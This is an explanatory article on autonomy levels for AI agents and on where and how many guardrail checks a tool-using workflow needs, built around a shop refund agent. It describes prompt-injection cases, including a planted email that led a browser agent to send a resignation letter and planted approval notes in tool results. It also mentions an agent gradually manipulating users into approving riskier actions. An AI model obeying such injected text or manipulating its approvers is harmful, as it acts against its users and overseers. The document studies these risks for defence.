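# Autonomy Levels for AI Agents and the Number of Guardrail Checks a Workflow Needs

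## Agents, workflow steps and guardrail checks

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools, such as a search engine, a company's order database or an email account. Unlike a plain chatbot, which only writes replies, an agent can change things outside the conversation, so developers add guardrail checks. A guardrail check is a rule, a classifier or a person that examines an input, an action, a result or an output and can allow, change or stop it. How many checks an agent needs, and where they belong, depends on what it can do before it answers and how freely it picks its next action. Published scales grade this freedom as autonomy levels.

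### The agent loop

A language model produces only text, so it needs a program around it to act. *How tool use works*, a page in Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, describes a strict division of labour. The developer tells the model which tools exist and what arguments each one accepts. The model writes a structured request, known as a tool call, that names a tool and fills in the arguments. The developer's application then runs the operation and returns the result.

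In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program assembles a prompt from standing instructions, the list of tools and the user's request. The model responds with either a tool call or a final message to the user. If it is a tool call, the program runs it, appends the call and its result to the prompt, and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model writes a final message. According to Bolin, an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before that happens.

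For example, an agent might handle refunds for a shop. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken and asks for the money back. The model requests the order record, and the application fetches it. The model then requests the courier's delivery report, a $40 payment to the customer's card, and an email confirming the payment, in that order. Finally, it replies in the chat that the refund is on its way. Each tool call together with its result is a step, so the agent has taken four steps. The workflow is all the steps between the customer's request and the final output (Bolin calls this a "turn"), and the trajectory is the record of the steps in one run.

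The loop lets the application check an action before it happens. When the model requests a payment, the request is only text in the application's memory until the application runs it, so the application can inspect the request and refuse. This isn't possible when someone else runs the tool. Anthropic runs a few tools, such as web search, on its own servers, and the developer's application usually receives the calls and their results together, after the tools have run.

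### Four places for a check

Microsoft's documentation for Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, lists four points at which a check can run. A model without tools has only two, the user's input and the final output. An agent also has the tool call and the tool result.

| Place | What the check examines | What it might stop in the refund workflow |
|---|---|---|
| User's input | The request, before the model reads it | An abusive message, or a request that has nothing to do with orders |
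| Tool call | The tool and its arguments, before the application runs it | A refund larger than the price of the kettle |
| Tool result | What the tool returned, before the model reads it | An instruction to the agent hidden in the courier's report |
| Final output | The reply, before the user sees it | Another customer's home address |

A workflow has one user request and one final output, while calls and results recur at every step. It therefore helps to distinguish a check definition, which a developer writes once, from a check run, which is one use of that definition. For example, a rule about the size of refunds is one definition, and it runs each time the agent proposes a payment.

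A guardrail check covers only the point in the workflow where it is applied. In Microsoft's example, an agent's guardrail scans the user's input and the final output for violent content but not tool calls or tool results, so violent content can pass to and from the tools unscanned. The underlying model's guardrail settings do not cover these steps either, because in Foundry the agent's guardrail replaces the model's entirely.

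The list of four points is a simplification. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, an open format for writing such policies, defines eight. Two of the extra points are at the start and end of a session, where a policy can examine the agent's configuration or the log. The other two are just before and just after each call to the model. These largely overlap with the basic four, since most of what the model receives is user input and tool results, and its output is either a tool call or a reply.

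### Three kinds of checker

A check can make two kinds of error. In a false alarm, it blocks a harmless action, such as the $40 refund the shop owes for the kettle. In a miss, it allows a harmful action, such as paying the same $40 to a thief's card. Fixed rules, AI classifiers and people tend to make different errors because they check different things.

A fixed rule is ordinary program code that gives the same verdict on the same facts. It suits questions that structured data can answer definitively, such as whether the amount is within a limit, whether the order belongs to this customer, or whether the agent looked up the order before changing it. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares the agent to a human support worker. Customers will sometimes deceive the worker, so the employer caps the refunds that any one customer can receive, and the cap works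 even if nobody notices the deception.

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, tested the limits of such rules. They wrote policies for customer-service agents in Lean, a programming language that can also verify mathematical proofs, and placed the rules between the model and its tools. A tool call goes through only if some rule permits that kind of action, every applicable requirement holds, no prohibition applies and the program can evaluate every rule without error. The retail policy, for example, requires that the customer has confirmed the exact exchange. Evidence of this comes from the shop's own systems, so a model cannot satisfy the rule by writing that the customer agreed.

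In simulated retail, airline and telecom tasks, agents without guardrails executed at least 33 calls that changed something and were forbidden by the policy, while agents with guardrails executed none. The agents completed 72.7 percent of tasks without guardrails and 70.9 percent with guardrails that gave a reason for each refusal, a difference that was not statistically significant.

That zero applies only to violations the rules were written to catch, and the rules cover only the part of the written policy that code can enforce at the tool. Sankar and colleagues also had an AI model judge each run against the whole policy, and it flagged 9.7 percent of the unguarded runs and 6.5 percent of the guarded ones. These figures are rough because the judge can make mistakes.

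Rules can also block too many harmless tasks. In a second benchmark, built from prompt-injection attacks, the same team let the agent read the customer's records but not change anything. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9 to 5.9 percent, but success on harmless tasks also fell, from 53.1 to 12.5 percent. In the telecom part, where the harmless tasks needed no changes, the rules did not reduce success on those tasks, which suggests that the missing permissions caused most of the overall drop.

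An AI classifier is a model that sorts content into categories, such as "violent" and "not violent". It can classify content by meaning and tone where no exact rule exists. According to the documentation of LangChain, which makes a framework for building agents, rules are fast, cheap and predictable but may miss nuance, while model-based checks catch subtler problems but are slower and more expensive. Many classifiers also have an adjustable threshold. In Foundry, a control set to "Low" flags content of low severity and above, while one set to "High" flags only the most severe content. Lowering the threshold should reduce misses and increase false alarms.

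A classifier's judgment is limited by the information it receives. Microsoft observes that classifiers often receive only isolated text, without information about which tool is about to run or how sensitive the data is. *AgentTrust* (2026) uses *Llama Guard*, a widely used content classifier, as its example. When *Llama Guard* is given a command that deletes every file on a machine, its verdict depends on the surrounding words and doesn't reflect that the deletion is irreversible. A rule, or a classifier built to assess actions, should check for irreversibility.

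A person can judge things the other two checkers have no information about, especially whether the user wanted the action at all. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, part of the documentation for its agent-building software, describes how a program pauses for a person's approval. When the model requests a tool that needs approval, the run records an interruption instead of executing the call. The application receives the pending call along with a saved state of the run, someone approves or rejects the call, and the run resumes from where it stopped. If the review takes a long time, the application can store the state and resume the run later. A person is the slowest of the three checkers, and their judgment depends on the information on the approval screen. An approver who sees "refund $40" but no card number cannot tell whether the money is going to the customer's card or a thief's.

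The three combine easily. For example, in Sankar and colleagues' policy, a person gives the confirmation, and a rule checks that it exists, matches the proposed call and has not been used for an earlier call.

### Why one check can cover a chatbot

Suppose the shop's system has no tools and can only answer questions about the refund policy. It can affect things outside itself only through the text it sends to the customer, and that text goes through one channel, so a check on that channel covers everything the system can do. The model may redraft an answer many times, but the extra drafts do not need extra checks because nobody sees them and no program acts on them.

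The argument rests on the absence of tools. Anthropic writes that a model can describe sending an email or updating a record, but needs a tool to do either. NVIDIA's *Agentic Autonomy Levels and Security*, which draws on the company's work securing AI systems, concludes that however complex the workflow, the main danger from a manipulated model is misinformation if the model has no tool that can take sensitive or physical actions.

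Misinformation can be serious, and an output check may fail to catch it. The chatbot might tell a customer that the refund period is ninety days when it is thirty, in a polite sentence with nothing in its wording for a classifier to flag. Because the output check already covers that sentence, a better check at the same point could have caught the error, and a check at a second point would have added little. Developers also check a chatbot's input, often to save money. OpenAI recommends running a quick input check before the expensive part of the work begins.

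Two technical conditions have to hold. First, the check must run before the text goes out. Many applications display a reply word by word as the model produces it, so a check on the complete reply has to delay the display. Second, the text must be inert. NVIDIA lists Markdown rendering, the conversion of simple formatting marks into a formatted page, among the ways data can leak. Markdown can include the web address of an image, and a program that loads the image sends a request to that address, along with any private data the model has written into it. A system that renders such text automatically therefore has a second channel through which data can leave.

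### When a tool acts before the answer

The argument fails once the system has its tools back, because side effects can happen before the final reply is checked. A side effect is a change that an action makes outside the model, such as the $40 payment or the email that confirms it. In the refund workflow, both happen before the model starts writing its final reply, so a check on that reply can suppress the sentence "the refund is on its way" but can't stop the payment. Bolin notes that a coding agent's "output" includes more than its closing message, and is often the code it has already written or edited on the user's machine.

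The closing message may not even mention the harm. Agents read a lot of untrusted data, which is content from sources that neither the user nor the operator controls, such as a courier's comments in a delivery report. Prompt injection is text placed in data that a model reads to redirect the model's behaviour. For example, a line in that report could instruct the agent to pay the refund to a different card.

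OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack on the agent built into the company's web browser. A model that OpenAI had trained to search for attacks planted an email in a test user's inbox, with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the resignation letter instead. A check on the out-of-office reply would have had nothing to examine, because the agent never wrote one. OpenAI used the discovery to train a more resistant model, but it expects that nobody will ever fully solve prompt injection.

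A check on the input would have seen only the user's harmless request, because the danger arrived later in a tool result. Classifiers that check tool results also have a hard task. OpenAI reproduces a 2025 email, written as a routine follow-up about company restructuring, that asked the reader's assistant to look up an employee's details and submit them to an outside address. The email worked half the time in testing. OpenAI argues that detecting such a message amounts to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

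Some designs check late to save time. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) runs a classifier only once, just before the final reply is sent, because a check after every tool call would make the agent noticeably slower. The classifier reads the whole trajectory, including tool calls and results, and then releases or replaces the reply. This lets it recognise harm that the reply conceals, but the tools have already run by then, so it cannot stop an action such as a payment.

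Oversight of an agent must therefore cover its control surface, meaning all the places where it can take in harmful data or cause an effect. For the refund agent, these are the customer's message, the order record, the courier's report, the payment tool, the email tool and the final reply. The nearest established term is "attack surface". The *attack surface* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines it as the points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. "Control surface" is wider because an agent can do harm with no attacker present. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* gives the examples of an agent that offers a refund it should not and one that sends more private data to an outside tool than the user expected.

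OpenAI divides the attack surface into sources, through which an attacker can influence the system, and sinks, which are capabilities that become dangerous in the wrong context. A deliberate attack needs both. In the resignation case, the source was the inbox and the sink was the ability to send email, so a check on outgoing email could have stopped the letter even though the planted message had gone undetected.

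The choice of checker still matters there. Microsoft's specification gives the example of a rule that checks the recipient of each proposed email and blocks any address outside the company. The rule would stop an agent from forwarding customer records to a stranger. It would probably have let the resignation through, since a chief executive normally has an address inside the company. A person shown the letter before it was sent would have known at once that it was wrong. The Atlas agent is designed to ask for the user's confirmation before consequential actions such as sending an email.

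## Two autonomy scales and what each leaves to be checked

An agent that asks for confirmation before sending an email leaves that decision to its user but makes many others alone. Autonomy scales, which are older than language models, grade how decisions are divided between a system and its user. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for rating the risk of agents that a company builds for itself, traces the idea to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remote control of undersea equipment and cites the levels of driving automation as a later example.

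Two recent scales grade the autonomy of AI agents by different criteria. An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University grades an agent by its user's role, which shows what that person can check. NVIDIA's scale, from February 2025, grades a system by who decides the order of its steps, which shows how well a developer can predict where untrusted data will go.

### The Knight scale: what the user still decides

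*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. The user is whoever makes the initial request, either a person or another AI agent. The five levels, L1 to L5, correspond to the user's roles: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer.

The essay applies all five levels to one agent, keeping the model, tools, computer and request the same. The request is for help with understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At L1 the user does the research, and the agent suggests search terms or completes lines of code. At L5 the agent delivers a finished report with charts, produced without the user's involvement.

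The same exercise works for refunds. So far, the user in the workflow was the customer. Suppose instead that the user is a shop employee who hands the complaint about the kettle to the agent.

| Level and role | What the employee still decides | What can pass unseen |
|---|---|---|
| L1, operator | The plan and every action | Small choices within a request, such as what a summary of the courier's report leaves out |
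| L2, collaborator | The plan, who does which task, and when to take over | Steps in the agent's tasks that the employee does not look at while doing their own |
| L3, consultant | Changes to the plan, and answers to the agent's questions | Any choice that the agent does not raise |
| L4, approver | Whether listed actions go ahead, and how to resolve problems the agent cannot | Everything outside the list, and the alternatives that the agent rejected |
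| L5, observer | Only whether to shut the agent down | Every action, until someone reads the log |

The user may lose the ability to take over between L2 and L3. An L2 user can edit the agent's plan and output directly, and can finish the task if the agent keeps repeating the same searches or invents references. An L3 user sends comments, pauses the agent and asks it to redo a step. An employee who spots the wrong card number could correct it at L2, but at L3 would have to ask the agent to correct it and then check the result.

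An L4 agent asks narrower questions than an L3 agent. In the essay's example, an L3 agent may ask what the user wants from the report, while an L4 agent picks a format and asks for a yes or no. In the kettle case, an L3 agent might ask how the shop would like to compensate the customer, while an L4 agent would propose sending $40 to a particular card and wait for approval.

At L5 the user can only read activity logs and press an emergency off-switch. Feng and colleagues suggest that the risks may outweigh the benefits in most cases, because simple errors can compound when nobody intervenes. They think L5 may be justified when a closed environment contains the effects, or when the material is so complex that a user's intervention would make the result worse.

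Each step up the scale therefore moves some decisions from the employee to automated checks, or leaves them with no check. If the approval list at L4 includes payments but not emails, only a rule or a classifier can stop an email to the wrong address.

The scale has a gap because it counts only the user's involvement. In the original workflow, the user is the customer. An employee's approval of large refunds is a check on the agent, but it would not lower the grade because the employee is not the user.

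The role names can also be confusing, because other scales use them differently. On the Knight scale they describe the user, and a user who is a consultant leaves the agent more freedom than one who is a collaborator. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares such scales, including one by Morris and colleagues that names the AI's role instead. On that scale, the AI has less autonomy as a consultant (level 2) than as a collaborator (level 3).

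### Approval without attention

L4 depends on the user reading what they approve. Feng and colleagues worry that a user who has otherwise disengaged from the work may rubber-stamp the agent's actions. They add that a misaligned agent, one whose objective conflicts with its user's, could exploit this by gradually persuading the user to approve riskier actions. An L4 agent also has to recognise which actions are consequential enough to need approval, and if it misses one, the user is never asked to approve it.

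There is some evidence that the form of an approval request affects how users respond. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users of the company's coding agent approve 97 percent of permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans it presents. Most prompts probably concern safe commands, so the high approval rate alone does not prove that users are careless. But when an approver does click through by habit, an L4 agent in effect works like an L5 agent, except that it pauses for approval.

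### Autonomy, agency and capability

Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency, though many writers use the terms interchangeably. They define agency as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which is limited by an agent's tools. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs all day in the background without supervision. An agent with many tools that keeps asking for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

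A developer worried about the refund agent can therefore reduce either its agency or its autonomy. Removing the payment tool reduces its agency and eliminates one way it could cause harm. Requiring approval for payments reduces its autonomy. The agent could still propose a harmful payment, but a person would check it first.

Capability, or how well the agent performs its tasks, is a third property. The essay's central claim is that developers can choose an autonomy level separately from capability. A very capable agent can consult its user before every action, and a less capable one can work alone on simple, well-defined tasks.

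Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, describe two systems at ExxonMobil that fit the claim. They grade what a system can do from C1 to C5 and what the company allows it to do from A1 to A5. One system works on data from drilling sensors. When asked to "find and fix data gaps", it can locate a gap, read the logs to diagnose the cause and start a job to fill it, so they grade it C4. The company allows only A3, where a person monitors the outcome and approves consequential actions, because a badly chosen job could corrupt other systems that use the data.

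The other system helps oil-field engineers, who review about 20,000 reports a year. It could operate at A3, but the company keeps it at A2, where it gives advice and people carry out every action. An engineer might catch a wrong recommendation, but wrongly sized equipment is very hard to correct once it is down a well.

Zheng and colleagues criticise the Knight scale because it has no procedure for choosing a level. Their own procedure uses the agent's capability to set the highest level allowed, then lowers the level until the risk is acceptable. Risk depends on factors such as the possible impact and whether someone can reverse the action. Feng and colleagues partly disagree with the capability limit, since they think a weak agent can have high autonomy if its task is simple. The difference may be small in practice, because Zheng and colleagues also accept that a less capable system may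 have more freedom within tight limits. Their two cases show that a company can give an agent less autonomy than its capability would allow. The cases come from the company's own staff and don't compare error rates at different levels, so they can't show whether the amount of restraint was right.

An agent's autonomy is harder to measure separately from its capability than it is to choose. Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation", in which the agent first attempts a set of tasks without a user. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it is rated L5. Otherwise a user helps, at first only approving or rejecting actions and then gradually doing more, until the agent reaches that rate. The least help it needs to do so determines its level.

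This could mix the two properties up again. An agent may fail when working alone because its developer made it wait for approval or because it lacks the skill, and its grade would be low either way. The difference matters for oversight because a pause the developer built into the payment tool will remain after a model upgrade, while a pause caused by lack of skill may disappear.

The essay also proposes that a third party issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. A certificate would apply to one set of tools and one environment, and the developer would have to renew it after changing either. For instance, a shop that gave its refund agent access to a new database would need to have the agent assessed again.

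### One product, several levels

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the Knight scale to 30 widely used products and found that most operate across a range of levels. The index is based on public documents and correspondence with developers. It did not test how the agents behave, and its information dates from the end of 2025.

ChatGPT Agent, which can operate websites from within a chat, ranged from L2 to L4 and required approval for sensitive operations such as a checkout. Perplexity's Comet browser was at L4 to L5 because it acted on its own after a user made a request. HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build their own agents, was at L1 to L3 while someone designed an agent. Once deployed, that agent could run at L5, triggered by a database change and without anyone approving its actions.

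Breeze required approval only by default, so one company may have a check before each action while another has none. Staufer and colleagues point out a related problem with chat products, where the same text box may lead to either a plain answer or actions on the web, and users may not anticipate which request will have real consequences. A grade is therefore more useful for a particular configuration, or a single kind of action, than for a whole product.

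### NVIDIA's scale: who decides the next step

NVIDIA grades the program's structure from level 0 to level 3 and recommends controls for each level. In the table below, sanitising data means removing or neutralising anything in it that could act as an instruction.

| NVIDIA level | Who decides the order of steps | Example from the shop | Recommended controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody, since there is one call to one model | A model drafts one reply | Ordinary software security |
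| 1 | The developer, in advance | The program always summarises the complaint, then drafts an email | Trace the data by hand, and order the steps so that untrusted data cannot enter sensitive tools |
| 2 | The model, at decision points that the developer fixed | The model sorts a complaint as damaged, late or lost, and each kind has its own fixed steps | List every data flow, isolate or sanitise untrusted data, and consider a person's approval just before sensitive actions |
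| 3 | The model, which can also revise its plan and decide when to stop | The refund agent | Trace untrusted data during the run, sanitise it, and consider a person's approval just before sensitive actions |

A system may need only some of the controls in its row, depending on how sensitive its tools are. NVIDIA counts a tool as sensitive if it acts with the user's authority, such as by making a purchase or sending an email, or if it changes something physical.

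NVIDIA recommends human approval only after other controls, whereas approval is the defining feature of L4 on the Knight scale. At NVIDIA's level 1, rearranging the workflow is often enough. At level 2, a developer should first try to eliminate a risky flow or sanitise the data, and add human approval if neither works. At level 3, rearrangement is usually impossible, so the developer needs to sanitise data as the agent retrieves it and add tracing where possible. Requiring approval for every potentially sensitive tool call is a last resort.

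### Counting the possible paths

The controls change between levels because the number of paths changes. A path is a sequence of steps that a workflow could follow. A level 1 system is a fixed chain, so it has one path.

A level 2 system branches but never returns to an earlier point, so it has a finite number of paths. If the model first sorts a complaint into one of three kinds and then chooses between two replies, there are 3 × 2 = 6 paths. A developer can list them all and mark the ones in which untrusted text reaches a sensitive tool.

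A level 3 system contains a loop, and the model chooses again after every step. If it has three tools and can use any of them at each step, there are 9 possible paths of two steps and 27 of three. In general, a loop with *b* choices at each of *n* steps has up to *b*ⁿ paths. Three choices at each step give 59,049 paths over ten steps and about 3.5 billion over twenty.

This is an upper limit for runs of exactly that length. Some sequences may be impossible, for example because a rule forbids a payment before the agent has looked up the order. But an agent that can stop early also has shorter paths, which add another 29,523 with three tools and at most ten steps.

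Even without loops, a system with ten fixed decision points and three options at each would again have 59,049 paths. But the developer of a level 2 system sets the number of decision points, while the number of steps in a loop depends on the run and may have no limit unless the developer imposes one. A more recent NVIDIA page, which still uses the four levels, recommends time limits and caps on resources. These keep the number of paths finite, though there are usually still far too many to list.

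A developer would have 59,049 possible paths to analyse, but that number has little to do with how many checks run. An agent that takes ten steps follows only one of those paths, so a check on every tool call runs ten times. A single check definition on the payment tool covers every path that includes a payment. There are too many paths for a developer to work out in advance every route by which the courier's text might reach that tool, so the check has to examine the call when the agent makes it.

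Path counts also leave out the arguments of each call. A $40 refund and a $4,000 refund follow the same path, so even a system with only one path may need a check on the amount.

### Taint tracing

A check on the payment tool can examine the proposed payment, but it may have no information about what the agent read earlier. Taint tracing provides some of that information by marking a run as tainted when untrusted data enters the workflow. From then on, the application either blocks sensitive tools or requires a person to authorise each use.

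For example, if the refund agent has read only the shop's own order record, the run is clean and the payment can proceed. If it has also read the courier's comments, the application holds the payment for an employee. The application only has to record whether the agent has read untrusted data, not which of the 59,049 paths it has followed.

At levels 1 and 2, a developer can do most of this on paper by marking everything downstream of an untrusted source as tainted and the rest as clean. If the shop needs the courier's comments only for its own claim against the courier, a fixed workflow could issue the refund before reading them, so the comments can't affect the refund.

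At level 3, the loop can carry the data to any later step. NVIDIA calls taint tracing "almost intractable" in the general case at this level but still recommends it. The two statements are compatible if the application marks the whole run as tainted instead of tracing which later steps the data influenced.

Marking the whole run as tainted is simple but causes false alarms. The refund agent reads the courier's report before every payment, so every run would be tainted and every refund would wait for an employee to approve it, including the $40 that the shop plainly owes. An employee who has to approve every refund may well start approving them without checking.

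Sanitising the report could avoid this. Ordinary code might extract the delivery date and a damage code and discard the free-text comments, so that an instruction hidden in them would never reach the model. The damage code could still be false, so a limit on the size of refunds would remain useful.

### One agent on both scales

The AI Agent Index places Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, anywhere from L1 to L4, depending on its mode. It asks before running commands or editing files when permission prompts are on. Automatic approval lets it take many steps without asking, though it still requests clarification when needed.

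It would be at level 3 on NVIDIA's scale whether the prompts are on or off. The model chooses each next step in both cases, and NVIDIA treats a person's approval as a control to add to a level 3 system, so adding it doesn't change the level.

The grades can also differ in the opposite direction. Suppose the shop runs a program every night in which one model summarises each complaint, another turns the summary into an apology, and the program emails the apology to the customer. The order never changes, so this is level 1 on NVIDIA's scale. Nobody takes part in a run or can intervene in it, so it belongs at or near L5 on the user-involvement scale.

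The two systems need different checks. A developer cannot predict which commands Claude Code will run, but with prompts on, a person has the chance to see the important ones. The nightly program is entirely predictable, so the developer knows exactly where to put an automated check, but no person reviews the emails to catch what that check misses.

Neither scale measures how much harm a system could do. NVIDIA states that a higher level on its scale means less predictable behaviour but not necessarily more risk, because risk depends mostly on the tools the system can use. Even a sensitive tool may be low-risk in a fixed workflow if untrusted data cannot reach it.

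*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, which adopts the Knight levels, simply calls for more rigorous governance as the level rises. That is reasonable when the tools stay the same, because fewer people see what the agent does with them at higher levels. It is less convincing for comparing agents with different tools. Feng and colleagues themselves point out that an L5 agent that can earn money by itself is about as risky as an L4 agent that can do so after one simple approval.

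Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) offers some evidence that more autonomous actions are not always riskier. Anthropic had its Claude model score nearly a million tool calls made by its customers' software, rating both autonomy and risk from 1 to 10. Automated system health checks scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. Some calls scored fairly high on both, such as attempts to build hidden ways of stealing access keys, at 8.0 for autonomy and 6.0 for risk, though Anthropic believes that many of these were security tests. The scores are a model's estimates, so they are more useful for comparing actions than as measurements.

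### How much autonomy users grant

A developer may permit a range of autonomy levels, but the user often chooses among them. Anthropic's February 2026 study also examined how people used Claude Code, which by default required approval of each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved every action in roughly 20 percent of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent.

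Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people who had used the product around ten times. A turn is a stretch of work between the agent's start and its next stop. Anthropic interprets the difference as a change of strategy, from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. It acknowledges that the difference could also arise because experienced users take on harder tasks that need more input.

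Monitoring works better for actions that can be undone. A programmer can usually test code and undo a bad edit before releasing it. An employee who interrupts the refund agent just after it has paid the wrong card can stop the confirmation email, but the money has already gone. Anthropic judged only 0.8 percent of the tool calls in its wider sample to be irreversible, but nearly half of that sample was software engineering. A refund workflow would probably have a higher share of irreversible actions.

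The agent's own pauses also provide oversight. Claude Code most often stopped itself to offer the user a choice between approaches, which accounted for 35 percent of these stops. Requests for missing credentials or access accounted for 12 percent, and requests for approval for 11 percent. On the Knight scale, the user is a consultant at some of these stops and an approver at others, perhaps within the same session. These pauses are less dependable than a check in the application because the model determines when they happen, and Anthropic says Claude may not stop at the right moments.

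The median turn lasted around 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then declined somewhat. A user who is away for 45 minutes may miss many decisions.

Human involvement also fell with task complexity in the wider sample, from 87 percent of tool calls on the simplest tasks to 67 percent on the most complex. Both figures are upper bounds because Claude, which did the classification, sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. If so, people tend to check less in the long workflows where NVIDIA's path count is highest and a developer's predictions are weakest.

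These figures come from one company and describe an earlier setup. Anthropic has since made auto mode the default on several of its plans, and auto mode reduces manual review of individual actions.

A later Anthropic study covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. According to a short news summary, *Anthropic's Report on Claude Code Highlights Human-AI Collaboration in Coding* (Miller, 2026), users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, while Claude handled about 80 percent of the execution. In the shop, a similar division would have the employee decide to refund the customer and the agent fill in the card number.

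## Counting the checks in a refund workflow

When an employee leaves the card number and the email to an agent, other checks must cover them. This section counts those checks in an invented workflow, a longer version of the kettle case. The employee asks the agent to settle a customer's refund, and the agent makes six tool calls and then reports back.

| Step | Tool call | Does the result contain untrusted data? | Does the call have a side effect? |
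|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the customer's messages | Yes | No |
| 2 | Look up the order | No | No |
| 3 | Look up the refund policy | No | No |
| 4 | Issue the refund | No | Yes |
| 5 | Update the order record | No | Yes |
| 6 | Email the customer | No | Yes |

When the customer was the user, the check on user input covered the customer's words. Here the employee is the user and the customer's words arrive in the tool result from step 1, so the workflow checks them there instead.

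### Fourteen check runs or six

A thorough scheme checks the employee's request, the final report, and every tool call and its result. A workflow with *n* tool calls therefore has 2*n* + 2 check runs, or 14 for this refund, which has six tool calls. Without tools, only the two input and output checks of a chatbot remain.

A scheme with fewer checks still covers the request and the report, but it checks a result only if it contains untrusted data and a call only if it has a side effect. With *u* untrusted results and *s* calls with side effects, the total is 2 + *u* + *s*. For the refund workflow, that is 2 + 1 + 3 = 6 checks.

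The lean count depends on sorting the steps correctly. If the order record includes a delivery note that the customer typed, the result of step 2 is untrusted too, and the total rises to 7. A look-up can also have a side effect. For example, a web search sends its query outside the shop, and the query could contain private data.

Some published designs run more checks than the thorough scheme, and others run fewer than the lean one. *SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that filters the user's request, checks each tool call twice before it runs, and filters each result. For each call, the system first checks whether the agent has permission to use the tool, then whether the call is safe. The permission check takes less computation, and running it first avoids safety checks on calls the system would refuse anyway. The system doesn't check the final answer, so it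 runs 3*n* + 1 checks in total, or 19 for the refund.

*PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) checks only the calls that change data, not look-ups. The paper tested customer-service agents on 50 simulated airline tasks, where six tools could change data, for instance by booking or cancelling a flight. Before each call to one of these tools, a second model read the conversation and the airline's policy. With GPT-5.4 as the agent, this came to 1.27 checks per task. The number is low partly because 24 of the tasks asked for something the policy forbids, which the agent was supposed to refuse.

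Kang and colleagues also tested what happens when untrusted results go unchecked. They planted notes in the results of two look-up tools, claiming that an administrator had already approved the customer's request. On tasks where the agent should have refused, a change went through in 11 of 96 runs without the checker and 2 of 96 with it, and neither of those two traced directly to the planted note. A check on side effects can therefore make up for some missing checks on results. Kang and colleagues caution that this resistance to planted notes may be specific to the ones they used.

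### What grows with the number of steps

Now suppose the employee asks the agent to settle 50 refunds in one run, and the agent repeats all six calls for each, making 300 tool calls in total. The thorough scheme needs 602 check runs, and the lean scheme needs 2 + 50 + 150 = 202.

| Quantity | Formula | One refund (6 steps) | 50 refunds (300 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check runs, thorough scheme | 2*n* + 2 | 14 | 602 |
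| Check runs, lean scheme | 2 + *u* + *s* | 6 | 202 |
| Check definitions | Set by the tools and the places to check | 14 or 6 | 14 or 6 |
| Pairs of steps | *n*(*n* − 1)/2 | 15 | 44,850 |
| Possible paths | Up to 6ⁿ | 46,656 | A number with 234 digits |

Each extra refund adds 12 check runs in the thorough scheme and 4 in the lean one. Processing 50 refunds in separate workflow runs would take 700 check runs in the thorough scheme and 300 in the lean one, because each workflow run would have its own request and report to check. Combining the refunds into one workflow run saves 98 check runs in either scheme, but a single check on the final report then has to catch a mistake in any of the 50 refunds.

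A second refund adds no definitions because it reuses the checks that the developer wrote for the first. The number of definitions grows when the developer adds tools. A seventh tool, perhaps for issuing gift cards, could add two definitions, one for its calls and one for its results, even if the agent rarely used it.

The number of definitions depends partly on how checks are grouped. A developer could write one general check for each of the four places and reuse it for every tool, which would make four definitions instead of 14. *AgentTrust* describes a checker that compares each proposed action with 170 rules, which could count as one definition or 170. Kang and colleagues used one set of instructions for the checking model and a separate checklist for each of the six tools. They used those checklists in about 250 check runs over 200 simulated conversations. A language model had written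 the checklists from the airline's policy, so even tool-specific definitions need not take much human work.

Pairs of steps matter because some harm involves two steps, such as refunding the same order in step 4 and again in step 10. When a run is long, ten times as many steps produce about a hundred times as many pairs. One rule can compare each new refund with all the previous ones by looking for an earlier refund on the same order, so the shop doesn't need 44,850 checks, one for each pair. The exponential growth in possible paths doesn't add check runs either.

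Longer workflows therefore need more check runs, but not more check definitions. Even the number of runs may barely increase if the extra steps are harmless. Suppose an agent reads 200 of the shop's own trusted files and then sends one email. The thorough scheme needs 404 check runs for these 201 calls, while the lean scheme needs only 3. If the agent reads 200 web pages instead, the lean scheme needs 203. The number of runs in the lean scheme depends on how often the agent reads untrusted data or changes something.

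Real workflows are less regular than the example. An agent settling 50 refunds would probably look up the policy only once, which would cut the thorough count from 602 to 504 and leave the lean count at 202. Checks can also add steps, since a blocked agent may ask the customer for a missing confirmation and try again. *ToolSafe* (2026) reports the opposite effect for a checker that gives the agent feedback on unsafe calls. On a benchmark with prompt-injection attacks, an agent using GPT-4o averaged 3.79 steps with the feedback, down from 6.37, although it had about 36 percent more text to read. The attacks succeeded far less often, so the agent may have taken fewer steps partly because it stopped following the attackers' instructions.

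### How much each check reads

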